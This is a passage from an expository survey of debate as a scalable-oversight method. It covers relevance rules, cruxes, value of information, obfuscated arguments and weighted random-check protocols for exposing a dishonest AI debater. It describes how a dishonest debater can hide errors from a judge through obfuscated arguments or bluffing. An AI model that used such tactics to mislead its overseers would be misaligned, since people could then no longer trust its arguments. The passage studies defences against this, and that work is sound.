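Under Prakken's rules, a debater who ignores a relevant question is losing for as long as the question goes unanswered. This would have helped in the early OpenAI trials, where dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions. The rules are less effective against a debater who asks too many questions. Prakken points out that a player can always filibuster by challenging the premises of each new argument. Each challenge can be relevant, because a single unanswered one is enough to put the claim's defender in a losing position. A debate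 would still need a limit on its length, or a judge who can check some premises and rule on them.

The strict definition of relevance can also cause a problem when the defender offers several answers at once. If the defender has answered D with both E and F, refuting only one of them leaves A standing. A challenger who may only make moves that change the result could therefore never start to refute either, even if both were false. Prakken's strict rules avoid this by applying the same test to the defender. Once E has answered D, adding F would not change the result, so the defender must wait to use F until E is refuted.

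He also defines a weaker kind of relevance for debates in which the sides can't reply to each other immediately, as in a parliament. A move is weakly relevant if it gives the speaker a new way of winning or takes one away from the other side. E and F give the defender two ways of winning the argument about the signature. An attack on E removes one of them, so it is weakly relevant but not strictly relevant. Weak relevance lets the challenger start attacking a set of backup arguments one at a time, but it also lets debaters take up the judge's time with attacks that make no difference on their own.

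In both versions, relevance depends only on the structure of the dispute. Prakken notes that the argument "you owe me money because the earth is round" could count as relevant. Someone still has to decide whether an argument that appears to attack a claim has anything to do with it.

### Asking only what could still change the answer

An investigator faces a similar problem before anyone has made the arguments. Whether some of those arguments exist depends on what the investigation finds. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* calls a conclusion stable if its status will be the same however the open questions are resolved. When a conclusion isn't stable, an open question is relevant if resolving it could help settle the conclusion.

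Suppose the museum doesn't yet know whether C, E and F each face a sound objection. There are eight possible combinations, and the attribution survives in the three where C faces no sound objection and at most one of E and F does. At first, all three questions are relevant. If the museum finds a sound objection to C, it can stop, because the attribution falls. If it instead finds that F is secure, it no longer needs to ask about E, only about C.

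Odekerken's *Justification, Stability and Relevance for Transparent and Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* describes a procedure of this kind for the Netherlands Police. The system gives provisional advice and checks whether any missing information could change it. If so, it asks a human analyst for the information worth investigating, and repeats this until the advice is final or the analyst stops. The police use the approach to help members of the public decide whether to report online trade fraud, and to classify suspect web shops. Hundreds of people a day have used the fraud system since September 2019, so the approach can work at some scale. Unlike a debater, though, the analyst has no stake in the answer.

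Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, distinguish questions that need an answer in some situations from questions that need one in every situation. They ask whether a particular set of arguments is an extension, but the distinction is also useful for a single conclusion. To be sure that the attribution stands, the museum must rule out an objection to C whatever else it learns, but it can then rule out an objection to either E or F. In a debate with time for only one check, the natural claim to press is one that needs an answer in every situation, such as C.

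Finding the relevant questions can take a lot of computation. With 20 open questions, there are more than a million combinations of answers. Under grounded semantics, the result for any one combination is quick to compute, but *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* proves that deciding whether a question is relevant is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If the judge instead requires an argument to belong to every preferred extension, then, as far as anyone knows, computing the result for a single combination is already harder than deciding relevance under grounded semantics, and deciding relevance is harder still.

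Some methods reduce the computation needed. Xiong and Zhang found fast methods for their question under several semantics, though not under the grounded one. Odekerken has a fast approximate test for stability that never classifies an unstable conclusion as stable but misses some stable ones, which leads to unnecessary questions. Computation is unlikely to be the main difficulty in most debates, since a dozen open questions give only 4,096 combinations.

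### Cruxes

People can also look for the claims that decide a disagreement without drawing a network of attacks. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for this called double crux. If learning that belief B is wrong would change your mind about belief A, then B is a crux for A. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

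In CFAR's example, one person thinks middle-school pupils should wear uniforms and another disagrees. The first believes uniforms reduce class distinctions, because rich and poor pupils can't judge each other by their clothes. The second thinks this is nonsense. If changing their mind about class distinctions would also change each person's mind about uniforms, they have found a double crux and can stop arguing about uniforms in general.

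The two people first make their disagreement concrete. Each then looks for their own cruxes, preferably before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. When they find a shared crux, they imagine it settled each way and check that they would change their minds. They then repeat the process with that crux until they reach something they can look up or test. This resembles recursion in a debate, except that the two people choose together which claim to examine next.

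The evidence that double crux works is mostly the experience of people who teach it. CFAR says that even clumsy attempts seem to help, but also that it doesn't fully understand how people find their cruxes. Sabien's later handbook version, *Double Crux*, is labelled "Preliminary/tentative". When an opinion rests on a balance of considerations, as many do, there may be no single claim that would change either person's mind. Even if each person has a crux, the two cruxes may be different.

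A belief can rest on several claims without depending on any one of them. CFAR describes a person who has "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" and advises them just to say so and carry on. If all eight hold, it takes four losses to overturn the belief. If only five hold, each of them is a crux. *A taxonomy of cruxes* calls a group of considerations a conjunctive crux if none of them would change a person's mind alone but all of them together would, and reports that such groups are common.

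Double crux also relies on good faith. CFAR observes that in an ordinary argument people have an incentive to hide how their beliefs fit together, so that the other side's attacks miss. The incentive is stronger in a zero-sum debate. A defender who has to name its own crux has an incentive to name the claim it can defend best. If the challenger names the crux instead, the defender can deny that it matters.

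The judge can partly remedy such a denial by assuming that the disputed claim is false and asking whether the conclusion still stands. A defender who says that C is not a crux would then have to find another answer to the objection about the pigment. If it can't, C is a crux and the defender must defend it. This takes an extra round, and the judge has to follow how the claims fit together. A stricter remedy would hold debaters to everything they have said, but Prakken gives an example in which that goes wrong. A defender drops one reason in favour of a better one but still counts as committed to the first, and so is not allowed to make the reply that would win.

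### What an answer is worth

The judge is usually uncertain about several claims and has time to check only one, so it isn't enough to sort claims into those that decide the outcome and those that don't. Decision theorists compare possible checks by their expected value of information, which is how much learning the answer would improve the judge's decision on average.

Suppose the judge must accept or reject a conclusion, minds both kinds of mistake equally, and thinks the conclusion has probability *p* of being true. Without a check, the judge's best verdict is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). A check moves *p* to a new probability that depends on the answer. The value of the check is the average of the new max(*p*, 1 − *p*) over the possible answers, minus the original max(*p*, 1 − *p*). If some checks take more effort than others, the judge should subtract a penalty for effort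 as well. A check has no value if every possible answer would leave the verdict the same.

In the painting example, say the judge thinks C has a 90% chance of surviving a close look, E 60% and F 95%, and that these chances are independent. The attribution stands if C and at least one of E and F survive. The probability of this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.05), or 88.2%, so the judge would accept the attribution.

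| Claim to check | Chance that it fails | Probability of A if it fails | New verdict if it fails | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 0% | Reject | 10 points |
| E | 40% | 85.5% | Accept | None |
| F | 5% | 54% | Accept | None |

The judge should check C. Checking E would waste time, because the judge would accept the attribution whether E is true or false. A challenger looking for the step most likely to be false would still attack E, which is four times as likely to be false as C.

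A simpler rule is to press the claim whose answer is most likely to change the verdict. This usually picks the same claim, but it doesn't account for how likely the old verdict was to be wrong. A check with a 30% chance of lowering the judge's probability to 45% would change the verdict three times as often as checking C. It would improve accuracy by only three percentage points, because at 45% the new verdict is nearly as likely to be wrong as the old one.

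Valuing checks one at a time can also miss the value of combining them. Checking E or F alone is worth nothing, but checking both is worth two points, because there is a 2% chance that both fail. If F fails, checking E becomes worth 40 points. A judge with time for several checks should therefore consider combinations and recalculate after each answer.

The calculation requires probabilities for all these claims, and the judge knows less than either debater. A debater could supply the probabilities but would have a reason to skew them. The defender would want the judge to believe that C is almost certain, so that nobody checks it.

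### Who draws the network

Someone also has to decide which arguments there are and which ones attack which. Dung takes this as given, but in a real debate it is often the main point of disagreement. The defender is excused from defending E only because F defeats D. If F is a bad argument that only looks like an answer to D, the judge has excused the wrong claim. A defender could even add weak backup arguments on purpose to make each of its doubtful claims look unnecessary. Prakken's strict rule, which keeps backups in reserve, makes this harder.

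Language models could help to draw the network or to judge it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses argumentation semantics to evaluate how existing models reason about debates, without training them further. *GRASP* (2026) describes a deterministic way to rank arguments in a graph of their interactions. But a ranking by strength is not enough for a selection rule, because E could come last and still not be worth attacking.

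Dung's networks also have no majority rule. One undefeated attack is enough to defeat an argument, and further attacks add nothing. This works for the painting, where one sound objection about the pigment would settle the matter, but not for the pile of studies, where the conclusion depends on how many are good. To represent that case, the challenger would have to claim that fewer than 50 studies hold up, which is nearly as hard to check as the original conclusion.

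### Trying the rule on the studies and the chain

With 66 of 99 studies in support, no single study is a crux, because removing one leaves 65 and the conclusion needs only 50. An honest defender who is wrong about one study can therefore give it up and still win. But if the judge considers only one attack at a time, a defender who is wrong about 17 studies never has to defend any of them, even though removing all 17 would leave 49, too few to support the conclusion.

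The smallest groups of studies that decide the outcome have 17 members each, and there are about 2.5 quadrillion such groups. Even a challenger who knows which studies are bad must get the judge to reject 17 of them to overturn the conclusion. The rule protects the honest defender but needs at least 17 checks, whereas a rule that ends the debate at the first error would need one.

The judge can't assume that so many errors are unlikely. If each of the 66 studies independently had a 10% chance of being bad, the chance of 17 or more bad ones would be about one in 5,000, but a defender arguing for a false conclusion does not choose its studies at random.

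If the defender claims only 50 supporting studies, all 50 are cruxes, because a successful attack on any one of them is enough to defeat the conclusion. The other 49 are not cruxes, because the defender already says they don't support the conclusion, and finding that one did would only raise the count to 51. The rule narrows the choice from 99 studies to 50 but doesn't determine which of those to check. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on the claim's sensitivity, meaning how easily a few hidden errors can reverse it.

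The rule does worse on the 64-step chain, where it excludes nothing. The result is right only if every step is right, so every step is a crux, and so is every block of steps in the argument tree. Choosing steps by the value of information does no better than attacking the step most likely to be false. If the judge starts out inclined to accept the result, the value of checking a step is the probability that the step is wrong.

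If a result depends on 64 steps, like the 64 human judgements in the doubly-efficient scheme, and each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the result has a 53% chance of being right. With a 2% error rate, that chance falls to 27%. In the first case, checking any one step raises the judge's chance of reaching the correct verdict by one percentage point. In the second, the judge starts out inclined to reject the result, and no single check can change the verdict. Finding an error would confirm the rejection, and finding that a step is right would raise the result's chance of being right only to 28%.

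The defender marks all 64 steps correct, so in the argument as presented, every step is a crux. In fact step 39 is wrong, and this makes it the only real crux, because correcting it is the only single change that would make the result right. A challenger could use this to choose which step to press only if it had already found the mistake.

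## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Suppose the challenger knows that the 64-step calculation has the wrong result, because it got a different answer by a quicker method. It doesn't know which step is wrong, and each step would take it days to check. Being allowed to attack the weakest step doesn't help, because all 64 look equally likely to contain the error. The debate therefore reaches the faulty step, step 39, only one time in 64, as it would if the challenger chose at random. Requiring the defender to justify the cruxes doesn't help either, because every step is a crux.

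Repeating the debate is an inefficient way to find the error. The judge would need about 147 debates, each ending in a check of one randomly chosen step, for a 90% chance of finding it. Checking 58 different steps directly would give the same chance.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can often deliberately produce what they call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, and a few flawed steps are enough to invalidate it. But neither debater knows where the flaws are, and the argument is too large for any simple search to find one. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when the best play takes too much computation. Barnes and Christiano reported that this happened in debates between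 people, in ordinary language.

### Two claims about a 617-digit number

Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories, a security company, made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge. Nobody has publicly factored it.

The honest debater says that the number has factors and offers a primality test as evidence. Such a test can show that a number is not prime without finding what divides it. For example, if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power *n* − 1 by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The honest debater makes two claims about the test, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it indicates that a number has factors.

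The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. It picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If it could reliably tell, it could find a factor by halving the search range about a thousand times.

Barnes and Christiano's wording of the example needs a small correction. When a number is the product of two different primes, one lies below its square root and the other above. The claim that there is no factor above X must therefore be false if X is below the square root, and the claim that there is none below X must be false if X is above it. Either way, the honest debater could find a claim to attack. The difficulty returns if both claims cover only numbers up to the square root. The dishonest debater needs only that range, because any number that isn't prime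 has a factor in it.

The example assumes that factoring is hard. No published method would factor a number this large on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but nobody has proved that such a method can't exist, and a large enough quantum computer could do it. Assumptions like this can fail. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If factoring turned out to be easy, the example would no longer work, but the same problem would still arise wherever it is easier to learn that an error exists than to find it.

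### Why the two cases look alike

The honest debater can only reply that one of the two claims about X must be wrong, because its own argument is good. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the primality test, claiming that some step of that proof must be wrong even though it can't say which. As the debaters break both arguments into smaller steps, they keep reaching statements that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument turns out to be right, as does almost every step in the dishonest one.

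The judge's verdict then depends on how likely the challenger would have been to find a flaw if there were one. Suppose the judge is 50% confident in an argument, and the challenger finds no flaw in it. If the challenger would have found a real flaw 90% of the time, the judge's confidence should rise to 91%. If the challenger would have found one only 2% of the time, it should barely rise, to 50.5%.

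An honest defender with a long, correct argument therefore has to persuade the judge that any flaw would have been found by now. The defender may not know whether this is true, or may know it only from having seen many similar problems, which is hard to put into an argument. Accepting every argument that survives the debate would sacrifice soundness, because obfuscated arguments survive too. But if the judge rejects long arguments whenever the challenger insists that there is a flaw somewhere, the judge will also reject correct ones, which sacrifices completeness.

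Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to defeat a real debate. Checking the proof behind a primality test is far easier than factoring, so a judge could reasonably expect a competent opponent to find a mistake in the proof, but not expect anyone to find the factors. One reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't verify the whole honest proof. In other cases the gap in difficulty is smaller. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890.

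### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

The human debates were about physics problems, and the judges could reason carefully but knew little physics. To qualify, they had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published argument trees for three of these questions, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

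In these trees, the dishonest answers to the subquestions are supposed to add up to the dishonest answer at the top. The flaw could be a subquestion with a plainly wrong answer, or a place where the answers below don't support the one above. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without checking every node, and at all the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake. One reader noticed that in the example about the ball, the honest debater had spread its doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, which is what someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done.

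For comparison, Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of two honest argument trees. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, the honest debater's confidence was roughly 100% and the dishonest debater's was roughly 96%. A judge who is 97% sure of such a claim is closer to the dishonest debater's figure. Barnes and Christiano estimated that the judge would often need to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which is probably too much to ask of a layperson reading about physics.

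Even a judge who never made mistakes would learn little from checking one leaf. Suppose the honest debater says that every leaf is true, while the dishonest debater says that each has an independent 4% chance of being false. The judge would have to check 57 leaves, and find them all true, before the evidence favoured the honest debater by ten to one.

The honest side could also lose. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node, because its writer had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available. To repair the argument, the debater would have had to restructure that part around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

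These findings come from a small, informal study in which the same people built the examples and judged them hard to see through. Nobody had systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. People may also be worse than AI models at inventing such arguments, so the trials may understate the problem. Barnes and Christiano found examples in free-text debates too, but were less sure how much the tactic added there, because a dishonest debater could already be ambiguous or change the subject. Irving has since written that follow-on experiments in scalable oversight were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and he wants more trials with people and datasets that probe for it. The lack of later reports is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare.

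### What a judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust only arguments in which a random search would find any flaw. A small argument, such as one with 64 steps, can meet this condition because the judge or a debater can look at most of the steps. If an argument has a million steps and one hidden error, checking 1,000 steps at random would find the error only one time in a thousand.

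An argument can also meet the condition by being robust, meaning it fails only if it contains many errors. If the defender claims that 66 of the 99 studies support a conclusion, and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad. Ten random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one bad study. The judge would still have to tell this defender apart from an honest one who had made a mistake or two. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions lack arguments that are small or robust enough.

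In complexity theory, this is a drop from PSPACE, the class of problems the original debate proposal could handle, to MA. Barnes and Christiano's team had extended debate to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Both the PSPACE and NEXP results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

In MA (Merlin–Arthur), Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a single written proof. Arthur must check it in polynomial time but may toss coins. If the statement is true, some proof must convince him with high probability, and if it is false, every proof must fail with high probability. MA is much like NP, except that the checker may use randomness. Arthur must read the proof with no opponent to guide him, so he cannot check an exponentially large argument tree. Computer scientists believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE.

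Barnes and Christiano came to think that a judge can trust little beyond what an honest debater with limited computing power could itself verify. They concluded that an earlier hope was too optimistic. The hope was that a trained model, even without unlimited computing power, would have internal concepts good enough to handle problems whose human-readable solutions are astronomically long, and could explain to the judge only the parts in dispute.

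An expert's reasons may have a different structure from any argument a layperson can follow. A strong chess player may see at a glance that a position is lost, but might have to go through thousands of variations to prove it to a beginner. If an opponent supplied a list of variations containing one bad move, the player's feel for the position would not reveal where the bad move was. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with steps a layperson could check.

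Other oversight methods that break questions into parts have a similar problem. In iterated amplification, a model learns from a process that splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. If the split includes questions the model can't answer, the result may be wrong, and telling a good split from a bad one can require working through the whole tree of subquestions. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case based on debate would need, among other things, a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough.

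### Arguing about the shape of the argument

An honest debater who can't find the flaw could attack the way the opponent split up the question. In the factoring case, it could point out that the two claims about X are much harder to settle than the original question, and that nobody who knew the answer would argue this way. The judge could then refuse arguments of that type.

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would identify obfuscated arguments in general, but honest arguments had the same features. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but an honest debater also has to replace its intuitions with steps the judge can follow. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on many steps all being right, but the same is true of many honest arguments.

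In the comments on the post, a reader proposed debating whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. A respondent agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that the honest side could always win. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean, but can't give a reason beyond having solved many similar problems. An expert who finds an argument suspicious in this way still has to explain the suspicion to the judge. The respondent thought that debate is probably poorly suited to supervising knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Barnes and Christiano were already working on ways to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each conclusion through debate.

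Obfuscation may be harder than the factoring example suggests, because the liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps without contradicting itself. A commenter on a later post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), suggested that people might often be able to tell when a subject doesn't allow this. A respondent thought that milder cases are common, for example when a debater offers the best answer it has found so far and knows that more work might turn up a better one. Giving the challenger more computing time than the defender would often settle these cases, and the judge could check whether the verdict changes depending on which debater gets the extra time. Extra time wouldn't settle the factoring case, where even a great deal more searching may find nothing.

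### Writing the whole argument out

Another reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can follow. Each could then quote the other, and the honest debater could look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but works only for arguments short enough to write down. The method therefore reaches MA but not PSPACE.

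Requiring debaters to write out every step also removes much of the reason for having a debate. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone with enough computing power to check all the steps could have both sides write out their proofs and run a checker over them, such as a model trained to imitate a human judge. Doubly-efficient debate still needs a challenger to point to the bad step, but it also requires the defender to write everything out.

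*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the doubly-efficient debate paper, explains why meeting this requirement can take too much computation. Human judgement and an AI's reasoning are both forms of computation, so under a standard assumption in computer science, a version of the AI's reasoning that people can check should be only polynomially longer. That can still be far too long, because a model may answer quickly using shortcuts it learned from an enormous dataset, while the full justification may be about as long as the dataset.

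Recursion was supposed to let debaters settle an argument without writing all of it out for a human judge. Suppose an AI reaches a conclusion in 1,000 steps that only another AI can judge, and each of those steps expands into 1,000 that a person can judge. The fully expanded argument has a million steps. If the challenger can point to the bad AI step, the defender only has to expand that one, so the debaters write about 2,000 steps in all.

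But some of the 1,000 steps may depend on questions that neither debater can answer. The defender can claim to know all the answers and be wrong about exactly one. Since the challenger doesn't know which, it has to go through all the expansions, which again takes a million steps. In the factoring example, the defender likewise divides the possible factors into many intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the challenger can't tell which.

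### Planting a question with a known answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a fix in which the challenger shows that the defender is claiming knowledge it doesn't have. The challenger chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a copy of the defender that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. The challenger knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy can't answer correctly, the challenger may move the debate to this question and win there. Otherwise, the challenger must choose a step from the original argument.

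This works only if the challenger can make up questions of the right kind, along with their answers, and the defender can't tell those questions from the real ones. A defender that recognised the made-up questions could admit ignorance about those and keep bluffing about the rest.

Some questions are too hard to plant. Suppose the argument turns on whether some input to a cryptographic hash function gives an output that starts with a long row of zeros. To plant this type of question, the challenger would have to find such an input, which is as hard for the challenger as for anyone else. Planting is easy, however, if the question may name any output as its target, because the challenger can pick an input, compute its hash and ask whether any input produces that hash.

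Allowing every test to be reversed would guarantee that planting is possible, because the challenger could pick any candidate solution and, if it failed the test, ask the opposite question. But this would make some easy questions very hard. A computer can quickly find out whether two points on a network have a route between them of at most ten links. The reverse question is whether there is a route of more than ten links that never visits the same point twice, and no known method answers questions of this kind quickly in every case. A debate rule that required the defender to answer both kinds would make honest defenders lose.

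A commenter raised a simpler objection, that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". A respondent answered that repeated ignorance about similar questions would count against the defender, but only if someone could show that those questions were about as hard as the ones in the debate. The respondent admitted not knowing how to state that assumption in a useful form. Two later protocols try to deal with obfuscated arguments without planted questions. In one, the claim to test is drawn at random, with weights. In the other, the defender chooses it after the challenger has assigned a probability to every subclaim.

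## Choosing claims at random, with weights

If neither debater can say where an argument goes wrong, the claim to check can be chosen at random. Random draws don't depend on anyone's ability to find the flaw, so they still work against an obfuscated argument, and a dishonest challenger can't use them to steer the debate towards a true step that the judge will misjudge. But they can take a lot of work. In the 64-step chain, a random path reaches the error at step 39 one time in 64, so the judge would need 191 independent draws for a 95% chance of finding it, about three times the work of checking every step.

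In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe a conference organiser checking a schedule written by a language model for conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that two overlapping sessions don't share a speaker. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing the conflict, whatever the model answers.

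The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/(1 − *c*/*J*), where *c* is the lowest probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. Once the score reaches 20, the organiser accepts the schedule. If there is a conflict, the score can't grow on average, so it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the model adapts its answers as the questions go on.

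With 100 requirements and a 90% chance of doing each check correctly, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks, and even a schedule without conflicts has to pass all of them. In the 64-step chain, a judge who gets 99% of checks right would need 193 passed checks. If every mistake led to a rejection, a correct result would be accepted only 14% of the time.

The organiser can still follow up suspicions by tossing a coin each round to decide whether to draw a claim at random or ask about something that looks odd. The guarantee still holds, but each pass counts for about half as much. A judge could use a challenger's hunches in the same way without giving the challenger full control.

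Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with language models and did not measure how reliably people perform such checks. The checking model challenged whatever looked weakest instead of drawing at random. It accepted 12 of 198 deliberately wrong answers to hard science questions, and 18 of 198 when the researchers told the other model that the checker was smaller. These figures cover only two ways of cheating, so they can't replace the bound that random draws provide.

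### Spreading an error through the whole proof

Random checks do badly on the chain because the error is in one place. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known how to rewrite a proof so that an error anywhere shows up almost everywhere. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, starts from the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2, which contain one subtle error among correct lines. Rewriting a proof as a long list of conditions, each involving three bits, lets anyone who knows which condition fails show the error by reading three bits. But if only one of *n* conditions fails, a random check still finds it with probability 1/*n*.

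The PCP theorem (for probabilistically checkable proofs) removes this dependence on length by guaranteeing a proof format in which the checker reads only a constant number of bits. The checker accepts every correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement with at least some fixed probability. Repeating the check a few times raises that probability. Converting a proof to this format makes it longer, but only polynomially.

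Copying the bad line many times would not achieve this, because someone trying to pass off a false proof wouldn't copy it. One method that does work uses polynomials. Suppose each step of the chain squares a number and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime of about 13,000. The defender finds a polynomial *f*, of degree at most 64, such that *f*(0) is the starting number, *f*(1) is the result of step 1, and so on up to *f*(64). Now define

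*E*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + 1) − *f*(*x*)² − 1.

If every step is right, *E* is zero at *x* = 0, 1, …, 63, so *E*(*x*) = *Z*(*x*)*h*(*x*), where *Z*(*x*) = *x*(*x* − 1)…(*x* − 63) and *h* is a polynomial of degree at most 64. The defender writes out tables of *f* and *h* for all 13,000 or so values of *x*. The checker picks one *x* at random, reads *f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + 1) and *h*(*x*), and tests the equation.

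Suppose step 39 is wrong. Then *Z*(38) is zero but *E*(38) is not, so the two sides of the equation are different polynomials whatever *h* the defender chose. Their degree is at most 128, so they can agree at no more than 128 values, and the test fails at about 99% of the rest of the table. Reading three numbers will therefore almost always expose an error that checking a random step would expose one time in 64. A full construction needs a few more readings to test that the tables come from low-degree polynomials and match the stated start and result.

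The trick works by turning a formula for what makes a step correct into a polynomial. Squaring a number has such a formula, but nobody has one for judgments in ordinary prose, such as whether a careful reader would find a contract clause fair. If the defender can write its argument in a formal language, the judge can use a proof of this kind, or an ordinary proof checker, and hardly needs a debate.

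Theorists treat human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings are hidden. A result relativises if it holds whatever the oracle answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical theorem that interactive proofs with a single prover can decide every problem in PSPACE does not relativise. They quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which holds that an interactive proof result must relativise "in order to be relevant to AI safety".

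Even the first stage of the rewriting, which breaks a computation into small conditions, can fail when the computation uses an oracle. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (2026) notes that a checker with very little memory can't send the oracle a long question. For example, if the oracle is a person whose verdict depends on an entire long contract, a checker that reads only three bits of the contract can't tell whether the defender reported the verdict correctly.

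### Weights from the structure of the argument

If there is no way to spread errors through an argument, a judge can require arguments that are false only if many of their subclaims are false. Li and colleagues base a selection rule on this idea. They measure how much room an argument leaves for hidden errors and use the same calculation to decide how often to check each subclaim.

The attribution of the painting stands if C survives and at least one of E and F does. The defender says all three arguments are sound. If the attribution is wrong, either C fails or E and F both fail. A judge who picks one of the three uniformly at random will find a bad C only a third of the time. A judge who picks C half the time and E the other half will find an error with probability at least one half in either case. Choosing these weights doesn't require estimating how likely each argument is to fail, whereas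 calculating the value of information does.

The general method starts from sensitive blocks. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing the defender's answers to all of them together would reverse the conclusion. In the painting example, {C} and {E, F} are the smallest ones. Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, is the solution to a linear program, which is the problem of making a sum as large or small as possible within limits that are also sums. Give every sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more, and

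- maximise the sum of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks,
- while, for each subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks that contain *i* sum to at most 1.

The solution can be read as a strategy for a dishonest defender, who divides the weights by their total and uses the results as probabilities for choosing which set of subclaims to falsify. Each subclaim is then false with probability at most 1/ρ, so a single check exposes the lie with at most that probability. For the painting, {C} and {E, F} can each have weight 1, which gives ρ = 2.

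The challenger solves the matching problem, called the dual. Give every subclaim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more, and

- minimise the sum of *t*(*i*) over all subclaims,
- while, in each sensitive block, the weights of its members sum to at least 1.

The smallest total here equals the largest total in the first problem, ρ, by a standard theorem about linear programs. The challenger draws each subclaim *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/ρ. In the painting example, C and E can have weight 1 and F weight 0, which gives the half-and-half draw.

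These weights work for any false claim, however the defender hides the errors. Suppose the claim is false but the defender's answers about the subclaims imply that it is true, and let *B* be the set of wrong answers. Reversing the answers in *B* makes every answer correct, which reverses the verdict. So *B* is a sensitive block, and its weights sum to at least 1. The chance of drawing an answer in *B* is that sum divided by ρ, which is at least 1/ρ.

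A crux is a sensitive block with one member, so its weight must be at least 1. An argument with 50 cruxes therefore has a sensitivity of at least 50. A limit on ρ also limits how many cruxes an argument can have, although an argument can be sensitive without any cruxes.

### The debate with weighted draws

Before the debate, all parties agree on an aggregation rule, a number of rounds *d* and a limit on the sensitivity of each split.

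1. The defender splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. It loses at once if these answers don't yield the claim.
2. The challenger solves the dual problem for the split. If the sensitivity is above the limit, the defender loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws a subclaim using the weights. This becomes the next claim, and the defender has to stand by its answer.
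4. After *d* rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim. The defender wins if its answer matches the judge's.

If the first claim is false, each draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of keeping the debate on a false answer, where ρ is now the agreed limit. The defender therefore loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever strategy it uses. Li and colleagues also prove completeness, meaning that an honest defender of a true claim always wins, whatever the challenger does, if it can find an argument tree whose splits all stay within the limit and can answer every subclaim correctly. With *q* subclaims in each split, the defender has to answer *dq* of them in a single debate.

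The challenger only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. Unlike in the PSPACE result, it never has to know which subclaim is false. The guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate, in which the defender chooses, holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is each one's best choice however the other behaves. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

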